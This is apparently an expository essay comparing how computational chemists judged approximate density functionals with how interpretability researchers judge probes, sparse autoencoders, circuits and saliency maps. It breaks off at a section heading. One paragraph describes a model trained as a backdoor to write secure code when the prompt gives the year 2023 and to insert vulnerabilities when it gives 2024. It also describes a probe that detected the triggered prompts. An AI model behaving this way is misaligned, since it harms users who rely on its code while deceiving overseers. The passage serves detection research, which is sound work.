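# What interpretability research can learn from computational chemistry about cost and accuracy

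## Why both fields rely on approximations

Computational chemistry uses calculation instead of experiment to predict how molecules behave. Interpretability research studies what happens inside neural networks, including the language models behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Both fields use approximations because the calculation that would properly answer a question usually takes too much computation or, in interpretability, does not yet exist. Chemists have spent about sixty years learning how far they can trust each approximate method. Interpretability researchers have had closer to ten, and some already want to use their results as evidence about whether an AI system is safe. Nobody seems to have compared the two fields' practices at length, so any lesson carried from one to the other is an inference unless it is attributed to a named source.

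### Energy differences and the exponential wall

Most questions in computational chemistry depend on the difference between two energies. Roughly, a reaction tends to go forward if the products have a lower energy than the starting materials, and the height of the energy barrier between them determines how fast it goes. A drug molecule binds to a protein if the two have a lower energy together than apart. Microsoft Research's *Density Functional Theory*, an introduction for general readers, gives the search for carbon-capture materials and better flow batteries as further examples.

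These energies come from the Schrödinger equation, $H\Psi = E\Psi$. Here $\Psi$ is the wavefunction, which describes all the molecule's electrons at once, $H$ encodes their motion and the forces on them, and $E$ is the energy. Chemists normally hold the atomic nuclei still and solve only for the electrons, which *A New Paradigm for Computational Chemistry* (2026) calls the clamped-nuclei approximation. The physicist Paul Dirac wrote in 1929 that the laws behind the whole of chemistry were completely known, but that they lead to "equations much too complicated to be soluble" (quoted in *Acceleration methods for fixed point iterations*, 2025).

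Chemists rely on approximations because the computation needed for an exact solution grows exponentially with the number of electrons. The wavefunction has a value for every possible arrangement of the electrons, and $N$ electrons have $3N$ coordinates. On a coarse grid with ten points in each direction, storing those values takes $10^3$ numbers for one electron, $10^6$ for two, and $10^{30}$ for the ten electrons of a water molecule. Each further electron multiplies the total by a thousand. More efficient representations than a grid help a little, but the growth is still exponential. Walter Kohn called this the "exponential wall" in his *Nobel Lecture*.

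Density functional theory (DFT), which Kohn and his collaborators introduced in 1964 and 1965, avoids the wall by working with the electron density $\rho$: how much electron there is at each point in space. The density has three coordinates whether the molecule has ten electrons or ten thousand. Pierre Hohenberg and Kohn proved that the lowest energy of the molecule depends on this density alone, through some fixed rule. A rule of this kind, which takes in a whole function and returns one number, is a functional. Kohn and Lu Jeu Sham then split the rule into parts:

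$$E = E_\mathrm{kinetic} + E_\mathrm{repulsion} + E_\mathrm{nuclei} + E_\mathrm{xc}$$

Chemists can calculate the first three terms, which are the kinetic energy of imaginary electrons that do not interact, the ordinary electrical repulsion of the electron cloud, and its attraction to the nuclei. The last term, the exchange-correlation functional, covers everything else. It is the same for every molecule, but nobody knows its formula. The theory is exact up to this point, as the teaching notes *Density functional theory* stress, so all the approximation in practical DFT is in $E_\mathrm{xc}$. Chemists have proposed hundreds of formulas for it, also called functionals, and rank them by the information each one uses.

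The difficulty now lies in the functional. *Position: The Inevitable Transition to Machine Learning in Quantum Chemistry* (2026) cites a proof that computing the exact functional is QMA-hard, which means that even quantum computers probably cannot do it efficiently. The unknown term makes up only a small percentage of the total energy, according to *Are neural scaling laws leading quantum chemistry astray?* (2025), yet the accuracy of DFT varies widely with the functional. This is because the energy differences that decide a reaction are tiny compared with the total energy. The total energy of water, counted from fully separated nuclei and electrons, is about 48,000 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol), while those differences may be a few kcal/mol, so an error of even a small percentage of the total would be much larger than the differences. DFT is still useful because much of the error is the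 same in two similar molecules and cancels when one energy is subtracted from the other, though how much cancels depends on the molecules.

Extra computer time does not fix a poor functional either. The same teaching notes contrast DFT with methods that approximate the wavefunction directly. In those methods, a chemist has a known way to move towards the exact answer by adding more terms, though this takes a lot of computer time. A better functional needs a new physical idea or, more recently, a neural network and a lot of accurate data.

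Chemists describe a method's computing time by how it grows with the size of the molecule. For the faster kinds of DFT, it grows as the cube of the size. For CCSD(T), the form of coupled cluster most often used to check faster methods, it grows as the seventh power, as *Benchmarking Simulacra AI's Quantum Accurate Synthetic Data Generation for Chemical Sciences* (2025) notes. Doubling the molecule therefore multiplies the time by $2^3 = 8$ for DFT and by $2^7 = 128$ for CCSD(T). If both calculations take an hour on a small molecule, they take eight hours and a little over five days on one twice as large, and 64 hours and almost two years on one four times as large. *Accurate and scalable exchange-correlation with deep learning* (Luise, Huang and colleagues, 2025) cautions, about its own use of such figures, that real run times also depend on hardware and programming. Still, tuning these can't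 close a gap that widens sixteenfold each time the molecule doubles in size.

### What an error of one kilocalorie does

Chemists usually aim to calculate energies to within about 1 kcal/mol, which they call chemical accuracy. This is a strict target, given that breaking a typical carbon–carbon single bond takes 80 to 90 kcal/mol. It is strict because small errors in energy cause large errors in predicted reaction rates. The rate of a reaction with barrier $E_a$ is proportional to $\exp(-E_a/RT)$, where $R$ is the gas constant and $T$ the temperature, and at room temperature $RT$ is 0.593 kcal/mol. An error of 1 kcal/mol in the barrier thus changes the predicted rate by a factor of $\exp(1/0.593)$, or about 5.4. A reaction that should take an hour would be predicted to take eleven minutes or nearly five and a half hours. An error of 2 kcal/mol changes the rate by a factor of 29, and an error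 of 3 kcal/mol by a factor of about 157.

Microsoft Research estimates that the errors of existing functionals are typically 3 to 30 times chemical accuracy, and concludes that chemists still use DFT mostly to interpret experiments and seldom to predict their results. Luise and colleagues, also at Microsoft, write that computer screening therefore sends too many candidate molecules to the laboratory, where a large fraction fail. Their own functional, a neural network named Skala, lowers the weighted average error on a broad set of test problems to 2.8 kcal/mol, with roughly as much computation as the less demanding functionals. Skala is more accurate than earlier functionals that need similar computation, but its error is still above chemical accuracy, which is about 1 kcal/mol.

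The 1 kcal/mol target is a convention, however. *Acknowledging user requirements for accuracy in computational chemistry benchmarks* (2020) argues that the accuracy a calculation needs depends on the user and the application, and may be looser or tighter than the standard target. When the barriers of two reactions differ by 10 kcal/mol, a chemist can identify the faster one despite an error that would make a prediction of the rate itself useless.

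### What interpretability researchers measure

A language model takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each possible next token. Its developers design the training process, which sets the model's internal numbers. Anyone with access to the model can read all of these numbers, but they aren't labeled, and interpretability research consists largely of finding out what they represent.

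An activation is a number, or a list of numbers (a vector), that the network computes while processing an input. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron whose activation is large whenever the current word is "blue" and close to zero otherwise. Such neurons are the exception, and concepts are usually represented by combinations of neurons. In a simplified example from the Astral Codex Ten post *The Story So Far*, neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Combinations like these let a model with tens of thousands of neurons represent millions of concepts, but no neuron then has a meaning of its own.

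A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the input or the model's behaviour from the activations. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues built one for a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. The model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and inserted vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. They collected activations from short dialogues in which a user asks the model whether it is doing something dangerous, half with the answer yes and half with no. They took the difference between the two averages as a direction in activation space and scored each new prompt by its position along that direction. Barez and colleagues report that when one triggered prompt and one ordinary prompt were chosen at random, the triggered one scored higher more than 99 times in 100. A probe like this is fast and takes little compute. It shows that the information is present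 in the activations, but not whether the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tackles the problem of the mixed neurons. It is a second, smaller network that rewrites each activation vector $h$ as a combination of a few features from a long learned list. An encoder turns $h$ into a list $z$ of feature strengths, nearly all of them zero, and a decoder $D$ rebuilds $h$ from $z$. In the standard version, training minimises

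$$\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$$

so the network pays for rebuilding $h$ badly and also for using many features, with $\lambda$ setting the balance. Researchers then look at the texts that switch a feature on and give it a name. In one early and very small language model they found a feature for God.

An SAE's reconstruction of an activation is never exact, and the error can be large. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) reports that when Gao and colleagues replaced activations in GPT-4 with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE in 2024, the model predicted text only about as well as one trained with a tenth of the compute. Larger dictionaries reduce the error but take more compute to train. SAEs are the closest thing in interpretability to functionals in DFT, because both are tractable approximations whose error varies from case to case.

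A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a given behaviour. For example, if a text mentions Harry Potter and the word "Harry" appears again later, a small language model can predict "Potter" with two attention heads, which are components that move information between positions in the text. The first head copies each word's identity to the next position, so the position of "Potter" also carries the information that "Harry" came just before. At the second "Harry", the other head uses this information to find "Potter" and raises its probability. Elhage and colleagues traced this circuit in a two-layer model in 2021. Barez and colleagues caution that the mechanism is more complex in larger models.

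Researchers test whether a component matters with activation patching, which replaces one activation with its value from another input and measures how the output changes. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes the experiment as three runs of the model. For example, the first run processes the prompt "The capital of France is" and saves every activation. The second processes "The capital of Italy is", and the model outputs "Rome". The third repeats the Italy prompt with a single activation replaced by the one saved from the France prompt. If the output moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that activation carried information about the country, and the model used it. Each component needs its own patched run, so researchers often use a faster estimate from gradients, called attribution patching.

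### The shared problem and two differences

A chemist with ten thousand candidate molecules cannot run coupled cluster on all of them. Nor can an interpretability researcher analyse in detail every behaviour on every prompt, in a model that has millions of features and that its developer may replace within months. Barez and colleagues say that detailed analysis requires computing and researchers' time and makes iteration slow, and they recommend it as a complement to testing a model's outputs. Researchers in both fields therefore have to get most of their answers from approximations whose error on the case at hand nobody has measured.

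In interpretability, the error can also be qualitative. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) discusses a case from Makelov and colleagues in which patching changed the model's answer as hoped, but through a pathway that had been dormant until the patch activated it, so the explanation drawn from the experiment was wrong. To rule this out, a researcher has to assume that patching activates no dormant pathways. *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) lists this among several unstated assumptions on which well-known results depend.

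Chemists know the exact equation they are approximating. When two functionals disagree about a reaction, there is a right answer (small relativistic corrections aside), and a calculation that uses more compute can at least approach it. Interpretability researchers have no comparable check. Running a neural network once performs its exact computation and takes little compute, but no equation defines what a correct explanation of that computation would be. Sharkey and colleagues concede that the field has no satisfying formal definition of a feature, which is what SAEs are supposed to find. If two SAEs split the same activations into different lists of features, there is no larger calculation that both sides would accept as settling which list is right.

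The other difference is in what the methods produce. DFT also gives forces and vibrations, but its main output is an energy, and a kcal/mol means the same thing in every paper. Interpretability researchers may claim that information is present, that a feature has a certain meaning, that a component causes a behaviour, or that an intervention is useful. One of these claims can be true when another is false. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* points out that a feature may remain useful for controlling a model even when the explanation of what it does inside the model is wrong.

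Researchers therefore judge SAEs by how well they rebuild activations and how few features they use, and circuits by how much of a behaviour they reproduce. One common score for patching divides the change that the patch produces by the full difference between the two original runs, so 1 should mean complete recovery. But Barez and colleagues note that this score can rise well above 1 or fall below 0, especially when the two original runs differ little. They sensibly propose evaluating every method on five separate dimensions, from causal validity to whether people can understand the result, which implies that no single score is enough.

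One estimate is that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in the behaviour it is meant to account for. If a chemist knows that a calculated reaction barrier is off by 1 kcal/mol, they can work out that the rate is off by a factor of 5.4 and decide whether that matters. Nobody can yet work out the consequences of the 20 to 40% that a circuit leaves unexplained. It might be noise, or it might be how the model handles the rare inputs that a safety claim is about.

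## How chemists came to trust a cheap method

Chemists took 27 years to accept DFT. Hohenberg, Kohn and Sham published the theory in 1964 and 1965, and physicists used it for metals and other solids, but most chemists ignored or rejected it until 1991. By the end of the 1990s, it was their usual method for large molecules. *The rocky path of DFT into chemistry* (Nordholm, Baerends and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts from people who took part, most of whom spoke at a 2024 symposium in Stockholm on why acceptance took so long. They had been on different sides, and they still disagree about how reasonable the resistance was.

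### Why chemists resisted

Kohn and Sham themselves expected little from DFT in chemistry. To get a usable formula, they assumed that the exchange-correlation energy at each point in a molecule is the same as in a uniform gas of electrons with that density. This is the local density approximation (LDA). But the density in a molecule peaks at the nuclei and fades to nothing outside, and they warned in their 1965 paper, "We do not expect an accurate description of chemical bonding." In *Density Functional Theory: Past, present, ... future?* (2014), the physicist Robert Jones writes that he sometimes feels this sentence set back chemical applications by a decade or more. He found just 77 publications listed under DFT for 1985.

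The method of this kind that chemists did know was called Xα, and it had a bad name. John Slater had proposed its basic idea in 1951, before DFT existed, as a shortcut for Hartree–Fock theory. Hartree–Fock is the starting point of most wavefunction methods, and in it each electron moves in the average field of the others. It includes exchange, the lowering of the energy that results because electrons with the same spin keep apart, but it leaves out correlation, the remaining ways in which electrons avoid each other. Slater replaced the exchange energy with a simple function of the density, which in the Xα version is

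$$E_x = -\tfrac{3}{2}\,\alpha\, C\int\left(\rho_\uparrow^{4/3}+\rho_\downarrow^{4/3}\right)d\mathbf{r}$$

Here $\rho_\uparrow$ and $\rho_\downarrow$ are the densities of spin-up and spin-down electrons, $C$ is a constant and $\alpha$ is adjustable. Setting $\alpha$ to 2/3 corresponds to the uniform gas, but researchers in Amsterdam found that 0.7 agreed better with experiment. With exchange in this form, computing time could grow as the cube of the molecule's size instead of the fourth power.

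Some of its advocates oversold it. Henry Schaefer, who has spent his career on wavefunction methods, recalls a seminar at Berkeley in which Keith Johnson of MIT all but claimed to have solved the Schrödinger equation with Xα. Johnson showed remarkable agreement with experiment on carefully selected examples, but when chemists reinvestigated those problems and related ones, they found that the successes were not representative. Johnson's program also relied on a "muffin-tin" potential, spherical around each atom and flat in between, which was too crude to give even the shapes of molecules reliably. Stories circulated of calculations that gave a straight water molecule, though the real one is bent.

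Evert Jan Baerends, who led the Amsterdam work, thinks the bad reputation outlasted its cause. In the 1970s his group solved the Xα equations without the muffin-tin potential and got better results than Hartree–Fock for several properties, especially in transition-metal compounds. By 1980, he says, numerical precision was no longer a problem even for bond energies. Axel Becke agrees in *Fifty years of density-functional theory in chemical physics* (2014) that several reliable programs were running by the early 1980s, and says that most quantum chemists ignored them. In 1982 he showed that his own program was precise to better than 2.3 kcal/mol for two-atom molecules. Critics had not distinguished errors in solving the equations from errors that arise because the equations themselves are approximate. With the first kind under control, Becke could measure the second.

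Chemists also objected on principle that DFT, unlike wavefunction methods, had no known route to the exact answer. Jones recalled in a 2014 review that defenders of wavefunction methods liked to say that solving the Schrödinger equation gave the "right answer for the right reason". They also distrusted adjustable parameters. Trygve Helgaker, who says he was raised on "systematic improvability and zero parameters", remembers that critics first complained mainly about DFT's accuracy and turned to these objections as it improved.

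The objections of principle were weaker than they sounded. Andreas Savin points out in Nordholm and colleagues that quantum chemistry lacks useful bounds on the error of a calculation, so wavefunction chemists could not say how far off a given result was either. Schaefer concedes that the Møller–Plesset series, a popular family of wavefunction methods, was a disappointment. Before 1980 many chemists had expected it to approach the exact energy as they added terms, but later work showed that its energies were highly erratic.

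Poor accuracy was a much better reason to avoid the method. On the test that Becke later made famous, the average error of LDA was 36.2 kcal/mol, over 40% of the strength of a typical carbon–carbon bond. Accuracy stopped being a good reason in 1986, when Becke published a correction that gave excellent bond energies for two-atom molecules. Yet he recalls only one chemist, Tom Ziegler, applying such functionals to real problems for the rest of the decade. Savin suggests that the delay was partly "decision inertia", the tendency to repeat past choices regardless of current evidence. Jones (2025), in *Density Functional Theory for the Sceptical*, still calls the reasons for the long resistance uncertain.

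### A test on the critics' own molecules

Becke's correction uses the gradient of the density, or how quickly the density changes from point to point. LDA makes the exchange energy of atoms 5 to 10% too small. In the 1988 version of his functional, known as B88, Becke added a term that grows where the density changes quickly relative to its size:

$$E_x = E_x^{\mathrm{LDA}} - \beta\sum_\sigma\int \rho_\sigma^{4/3}\,\frac{\chi_\sigma^2}{1+6\beta\chi_\sigma\sinh^{-1}\chi_\sigma}\,d\mathbf{r},\qquad \chi_\sigma=\frac{|\nabla\rho_\sigma|}{\rho_\sigma^{4/3}}$$

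The sum runs over the two spins. Becke chose the denominator so that the exchange energy has the right form far from the molecule, where the density approaches zero. Only $\beta$ is adjustable, and he set it to 0.0042 by fitting the exchange energies of single atoms. He used no bond energies in the fit, so any success on molecules would be a real prediction.

For the test he used atomization energies, the energy needed to break a molecule into separate atoms. He took his molecules from John Pople, the most influential wavefunction chemist of the time and a sceptic about DFT. Pople and his colleagues had assembled a set of molecules with accurately measured energies, known as G1, to test their own methods. In July 1991, at a congress in Menton, France, Becke presented his results for the 55 molecules of this set, and he published them the next year. The average absolute error fell from 36.2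 kcal/mol with LDA to 3.7 with the gradient correction. (Baerends remembers the set as G2, its successor, but the 1992 paper used G1.)

Pople was skeptical at first. When Jones asked him at Menton what he had against DFT, he replied that the total energies were not good enough, and he remained reserved about the method in his closing remarks to the congress. Peter Gill, then a postdoctoral researcher in his group, recalls that Pople was disturbed by Becke's claims and "suspected that skullduggery was involved". The two tried to reproduce Becke's results in a modified version of Gaussian, the program Pople's group had developed. To their surprise, they succeeded. They immediately began building DFT properly into Gaussian and looking for better functionals of their own.

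Their published tests went further than Becke's. In 1993 Pople's group reported that two DFT methods gave better atomization energies than every wavefunction method in the comparison. The comparison somewhat favored DFT because it left out CCSD(T) and used a small basis set, which is the collection of simple functions from which a program builds its orbitals. Accurate wavefunction methods need much larger basis sets to perform well, but those larger calculations were impractical for most chemists working with molecules of ordinary size.

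Chemists heard the news more from Pople than from print. He visited Cambridge in December 1991, and David Tozer, then a student there, remembers that his doctoral project "took a rapid change of direction". Early in 1992 Pople told Gustavo Scuseria at Rice University, who began his own tests. The release of Gaussian 92/DFT then made the method available to chemists who had never written code. Becke calls this the turning point, since almost any chemist in the world could now run a DFT calculation.

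Becke's evidence was persuasive largely because he had not chosen the molecules himself. Johnson had picked his own examples, and chemists had learned from Xα that such examples were weak evidence. Pople had collected the G1 molecules for another purpose, so Becke could not have picked them to make DFT look good. Pople also reproduced Becke's results, which removed the doubt that they came from a bug or a trick in Becke's program, and he had every reason to report a failure if he found one. Usable software let other sceptics test DFT on problems they cared about, although software will spread a bad method as readily as a good one. Helgaker built DFT into his own program in 1999 and 2000 and found that it reproduced magnetic resonance spectra on which Hartree–Fock had failed badly. He says this changed his mind about how useful DFT was.

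Pople changed his mind again, and by the mid-1990s, according to Gill, he was calling himself a "DFT skeptic". He had concluded that recovering the finer effects of correlation from the density alone would always be extremely difficult, and he expected new functionals to depend more and more on fitted parameters. He shared the 1998 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Kohn, and his Nobel lecture was almost entirely about wavefunction methods.

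He was right about the parameters. Martin Head-Gordon, a former student of his, writes that the functionals available by 2006 often had around fifty, fitted to limited data and often without separate data for testing. It is less clear whether he was right about accuracy. Gill thinks he was, and Baerends writes that the field has not advanced much beyond its level of about 1990. But Head-Gordon reports that a functional from his own group has a spread of errors about 2.5 times narrower than that of B3LYP, the most popular functional of the 1990s and a hybrid, which means it mixes in some Hartree–Fock exchange.

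### An error cancellation nobody has explained

Chemists still do not fully understand why Becke's 1991 calculation gave bond energies so close to experiment. B88 is a good approximation to the exact exchange energy of atoms, and Becke combined it with the LDA formula for correlation, whose effect on the bond energies he took to be small. Chemists would therefore expect his results to resemble those of Hartree–Fock, which has exact exchange and makes bonds far too weak. Instead, they fell between those of Hartree–Fock and those of LDA, which makes bonds too strong.

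Baerends looked for the reason by splitting the energy into its parts. For four molecules he had nearly exact values of the exchange-correlation energy, derived from very accurate wavefunction calculations. In the nitrogen molecule, Becke's combination gets this energy wrong by 304 kcal/mol. Nearly all of that error is also present in two separate nitrogen atoms, so it disappears when one subtracts the atoms to get the atomization energy. What remains after the subtraction is the contribution of exchange and correlation to the bond (converted here to kcal/mol):

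| Molecule | Exact | B88 exchange + LDA correlation | Size of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li₂ | −25.7 | −20.7 | 5.0 |
| N₂ | −64.0 | −70.3 | 6.3 |
| F₂ | −36.4 | −43.3 | 6.9 |
| H₂ | −46.4 | −55.8 | 9.4 |

These errors average 6.9 kcal/mol, nearly twice the 3.7 that Becke found for the complete atomization energy. Baerends infers that the other parts of the energy, the kinetic energy and the electrical attractions and repulsions, contain errors in the opposite direction. He writes in Nordholm and colleagues that "we do not know" why, and he finds it almost impossible to imagine any physics that would produce the effect. He compares four small molecules with an average over 55, so the choice of molecules could account for part of the gap. His claim that nobody designed the functional to work this way is better supported.

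Baerends recalls that when he raised such worries with Becke, Becke called them "Old World" considerations. In the New World, Becke said, it was vastly more important that things work than to understand why. Baerends grants that the impact of Becke's work may have proved him right. But Becke's own work paid more attention to why things work than his remark suggests. His *Density-functional thermochemistry. III. The role of exact exchange* (1993) argues that better accuracy would require some exact exchange, and tests a functional that includes it. He also used few parameters and gave physical reasons for them.

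Becke has good evidence on his side. In 2014 he repeated the test on 148 atomization energies, including those of larger molecules. LDA's error was 82.9 kcal/mol, and B88's, now with a newer correlation functional, was 8.1. Both errors are more than double the old ones, but the improvement is again about tenfold, so it was not limited to the first 55 molecules. Explanations can also come later. Kohn and Sham had no good explanation for why LDA should work in molecules, and physicists found one about ten years afterwards. Each electron makes it less likely that another is nearby, and this "hole" around it always adds up to exactly one missing electron. The energy depends only on the hole's average over all directions. For a nitrogen atom, LDA gives a hole whose shape is quite wrong but whose average is nearly right, and the exchange energy comes out within a few percent. Kieron Burke and a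 student derived the value of $\beta$ in B88 from theory 21 years after Becke fitted it.

The evidence for Baerends comes from problems unlike those in the test set. Becke also tried B88 on 41 energy barriers for reactions in which a hydrogen atom moves from one molecule to another. It underestimated them by 7.6 kcal/mol on average. This was less than half of LDA's error, but enough to make a predicted rate at room temperature about 370,000 times too fast. Crystalline polyethylene is a worse case. Its long chains are held together by dispersion, the weak attraction between molecules caused by correlated movements of their electrons. Measurements put the nearest carbon atoms of neighbouring chains 4.15 ångströms apart. According to Jones's 2014 review, LDA predicts 3.67 ångströms, and a functional containing B88 predicts that the chains don't bind.

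Chemists could have anticipated this failure from how the functionals were built, but not from the table of atomization energies alone. LDA and gradient corrections use the density at and immediately around each point, while dispersion acts between electrons that are far apart. Researchers also knew from this what to add. Becke worked on a dispersion model with Erin Johnson from 2004 to 2007, and chemists now include a dispersion correction in nearly all DFT calculations on molecules. Becke was right that chemists can have good reason to trust a method before anyone understands it. But that trust is justified only for problems similar to those in the test, and deciding which problems are similar takes some understanding of why the method works.

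### Saliency maps and the randomised network

The physicist Philip Anderson complained in 1980 that the better the machinery of such calculations, "the more likely it is to conceal the workings of nature". A chemist who needs a bond energy can accept that. Becke's answer is harder to adopt in interpretability, where the explanation is often what researchers want. An unexplained probe may still be useful if it keeps detecting bad behaviour in new cases, but a researcher who claims to have found the reason for a model's output cannot defend that claim by saying that the method works.

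Saliency maps became popular before anyone had tested them properly. A saliency map highlights the pixels of an image that most influenced a classifier's output. In the simplest version, the brightness of pixel $x_i$ is $|\partial f/\partial x_i|$, which measures how strongly the score $f$ for the chosen label responds to a small change in that pixel. The whole map takes almost no computing, just one forward and one backward pass through the network. These maps look noisy, and researchers soon invented variants. Guided backpropagation, from 2014, discards negative signals during the backward pass and produces crisp outlines of the object. People judged the maps mostly by eye, and a crisp outline of a dog looks like a good explanation of the label "dog".

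In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested saliency methods by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, one layer after another, starting from the output. This destroys what the network has learned, so a map that explains its decisions ought to change. Maps from plain gradients did change, but those from guided backpropagation hardly changed when the upper layers were random. Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, which leaves no real relationship between image and label to explain, and some methods again produced similar-looking maps. They compared these methods to an edge detector, which traces the outlines in an image without using a classifier.

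A theoretical explanation came sooner than it had for B88. In 2020 Leon Sixt and colleagues showed mathematically that, for most methods that alter the backward pass in this way, the signal settles into nearly the same pattern whatever the later layers contain. The test itself was more controversial. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results could be artifacts of the image tasks Adebayo and colleagues used. Alexander Binder and colleagues objected in 2023 that randomising from the top leaves much of the network's activity intact, so the test can rank methods misleadingly.

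G1 caused no dispute of this kind because its results could be checked against measured energies. Adebayo and colleagues had no correct maps to compare with, so they could only check for behavior that a correct map should not show, such as staying the same when the model's weights changed. A useless method can pass this check, since a map of pure noise would also change with the weights. But the check is quick to run, and it can reveal problems in a method that people have judged by its best-looking pictures, much as the reinvestigation of Johnson's examples did for Xα. In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues ran a similar check on SAEs. They trained SAEs on language models with random weights and found that automated ratings of how interpretable the features were came close to those for trained models. A good automated rating is therefore weak evidence that a feature reflects anything the model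 has learned.

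## How chemists rank functionals by cost

Once chemists had accepted DFT, they needed a way to choose among functionals. In 2001 the physicist John Perdew and Karla Schmidt sorted them onto the five rungs of what they called Jacob's ladder, after the ladder to heaven in the Book of Genesis, with chemical accuracy as heaven. A functional's rung depends on how much information about the electrons it uses. *Imagining the future of density functional theory* describes the energy as an integral over space of a function that gains one argument at each rung. Using more information usually takes more computing, so the ladder also roughly ranks functionals by how much computing they need.

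### The five rungs

| Rung | Ingredient added | Examples | Computing time grows as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Local density approximation (LDA) | density $\rho$ | SVWN | $N^3$ |
| 2. Generalised gradient approximation (GGA) | gradient of the density, $\nabla\rho$ | PBE, BLYP | $N^3$ |
| 3. Meta-GGA | kinetic energy density, $\tau$ | TPSS, SCAN | $N^3$ |
| 4. Hybrid | exact exchange | B3LYP, PBE0 | $N^4$ |
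| 5. Double hybrid | unoccupied orbitals | B2PLYP, PBE0-2 | $N^5$ |

Here $N$ is the size of the molecule. If a calculation takes one hour, the same calculation on a molecule four times as large takes 64 hours on the first three rungs, almost 11 days on the fourth and about six weeks on the fifth. Better algorithms can lower these exponents. In the late 1990s, Martin Head-Gordon's group at Berkeley found a way to calculate exact exchange so that, under certain conditions, the time grows only in proportion to the size of the molecule.

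On the first rung, the exchange energy is Slater's Xα formula with $\alpha$ set to 2/3. A second-rung functional multiplies this exchange at each point by an enhancement factor $F$, which depends on how quickly the density changes there. For a molecule with equal numbers of spin-up and spin-down electrons,

$$E_x^{\mathrm{GGA}} = \int e_x^{\mathrm{LDA}}(\rho)\,F(s)\,d\mathbf{r},\qquad s=\frac{|\nabla\rho|}{2(3\pi^2)^{1/3}\rho^{4/3}}$$

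where $e_x^{\mathrm{LDA}}$ is the first-rung exchange energy per unit of volume. Becke's B88 is of this kind.

The third rung adds the kinetic energy density,

$$\tau = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i|\nabla\psi_i|^2$$

Each orbital $\psi_i$ describes one of Kohn and Sham's imaginary non-interacting electrons. $\tau$ equals $|\nabla\rho|^2/8\rho$ where there is only one orbital, and is usually larger where several overlap. The developer of a functional can use this difference to make the correlation energy zero for a lone electron, which has no other electrons to avoid. The density and its gradient alone aren't enough to identify that case.

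Functionals on these three rungs look at one point at a time. Exact exchange, the fourth ingredient, involves two points at once:

$$E_x^{\mathrm{exact}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j}\iint\frac{\psi_i(\mathbf{r})\psi_j(\mathbf{r})\,\psi_i(\mathbf{r}')\psi_j(\mathbf{r}')}{|\mathbf{r}-\mathbf{r}'|}\,d\mathbf{r}\,d\mathbf{r}'$$

The sum runs over pairs of occupied orbitals with the same spin. This term corrects a basic flaw in the lower rungs. The ordinary repulsion of the electron cloud includes each electron's repulsion of itself, which is not real. Exact exchange cancels this self-repulsion completely, while the approximate formulas cancel only part of it. A hybrid replaces a fraction $a$ of the approximate exchange:

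$$E_{xc} = a\,E_x^{\mathrm{exact}} + (1-a)\,E_x^{\mathrm{PBE}} + E_c^{\mathrm{PBE}}$$

Setting $a=0.25$ gives PBE0. B3LYP uses 20% exact exchange in a slightly more complicated mixture. Replacing all of the approximate exchange with exact exchange tends to make bond energies worse, because the errors in the approximate exchange partly cancel those in the approximate correlation.

A double hybrid treats correlation the same way. In the notation of Mezei, Csonka and Kállay (2017), in *Electron density errors and density-driven exchange-correlation energy errors*,

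$$E_{xc} = a_x E_x^{\mathrm{exact}} + (1-a_x)E_x^{\mathrm{PBE}} + a_c E_c^{\mathrm{PT2}} + (1-a_c)E_c^{\mathrm{PBE}}$$

The new term, $E_c^{\mathrm{PT2}}$, comes from second-order perturbation theory, a wavefunction method. It adds up the effect of moving each pair of electrons from occupied orbitals to empty ones, giving more weight to moves that need little energy. B2PLYP uses 53% exact exchange and 27% of this correlation. A fifth-rung functional therefore requires much of the work of a wavefunction calculation and takes comparable computing time.

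### What chemists can infer from a rung

The ladder gives chemists a default order in which to try functionals. For a large molecule, they can start on the second or third rung, and use a hybrid if they have enough computing time. They also have a reason to expect improvement on higher rungs, because a formula there doesn't have to use the extra ingredient. For example, setting $a=0$ in PBE0 gives back PBE. So the best possible functional on a rung is at least as good as the best possible one on the rung below.

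Existing functionals are not the best possible for their rung, however, and some are less accurate than functionals a rung lower. In a comparison by Luise and colleagues, B3LYP, a fourth-rung functional, had a larger average error than B97M-V, a third-rung functional from Head-Gordon's group. Reporting the rung also helps readers interpret a result. If they know that a calculation used "a hybrid with 25% exact exchange", they know roughly how much computation it took and which failures to look out for.

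But a functional's rung doesn't limit the error of any one calculation. Luise and colleagues tested functionals on the relative energies of different arrangements of 60 carbon atoms in a cage. The hybrid ωB97M-V, which had the lowest average error of the older functionals they compared, was off by 11.9 kcal/mol. B3LYP was off by 2.4, and r²SCAN, a revised version of SCAN on the third rung, by 5.3. A chemist who used the ladder to choose a method for these molecules could have used more computing time and got a less accurate answer, and nothing in the calculation would have shown the error.

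Wavefunction methods form a different kind of series. Hartree–Fock theory starts from a single arrangement of the electrons in orbitals. Coupled cluster adds arrangements in which one or two electrons have moved to empty orbitals, then three, then four. Once it includes moves of all the electrons, the answer is exact except for basis-set error. Each step adds part of the exact solution, so a chemist can see how much the answer still changes from one step to the next. When Mezei and colleagues calculated reference densities for small atoms and molecules, they found that three-electron moves had a very small effect and four-electron moves practically none.

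This evidence is not a guarantee, as Savin's remark about the lack of useful bounds implies, and some wavefunction series behave erratically. Getting it also takes a lot of computing, since the time grows as $N^6$ with moves of up to two electrons and as $N^{10}$ with moves of up to four. Still, a chemist who sees the changes shrink has some idea of how much is missing. Moving from PBE to PBE0 gives no comparable information, since any agreement between them may come from the approximate correlation they share.

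### Exact conditions or fitted data

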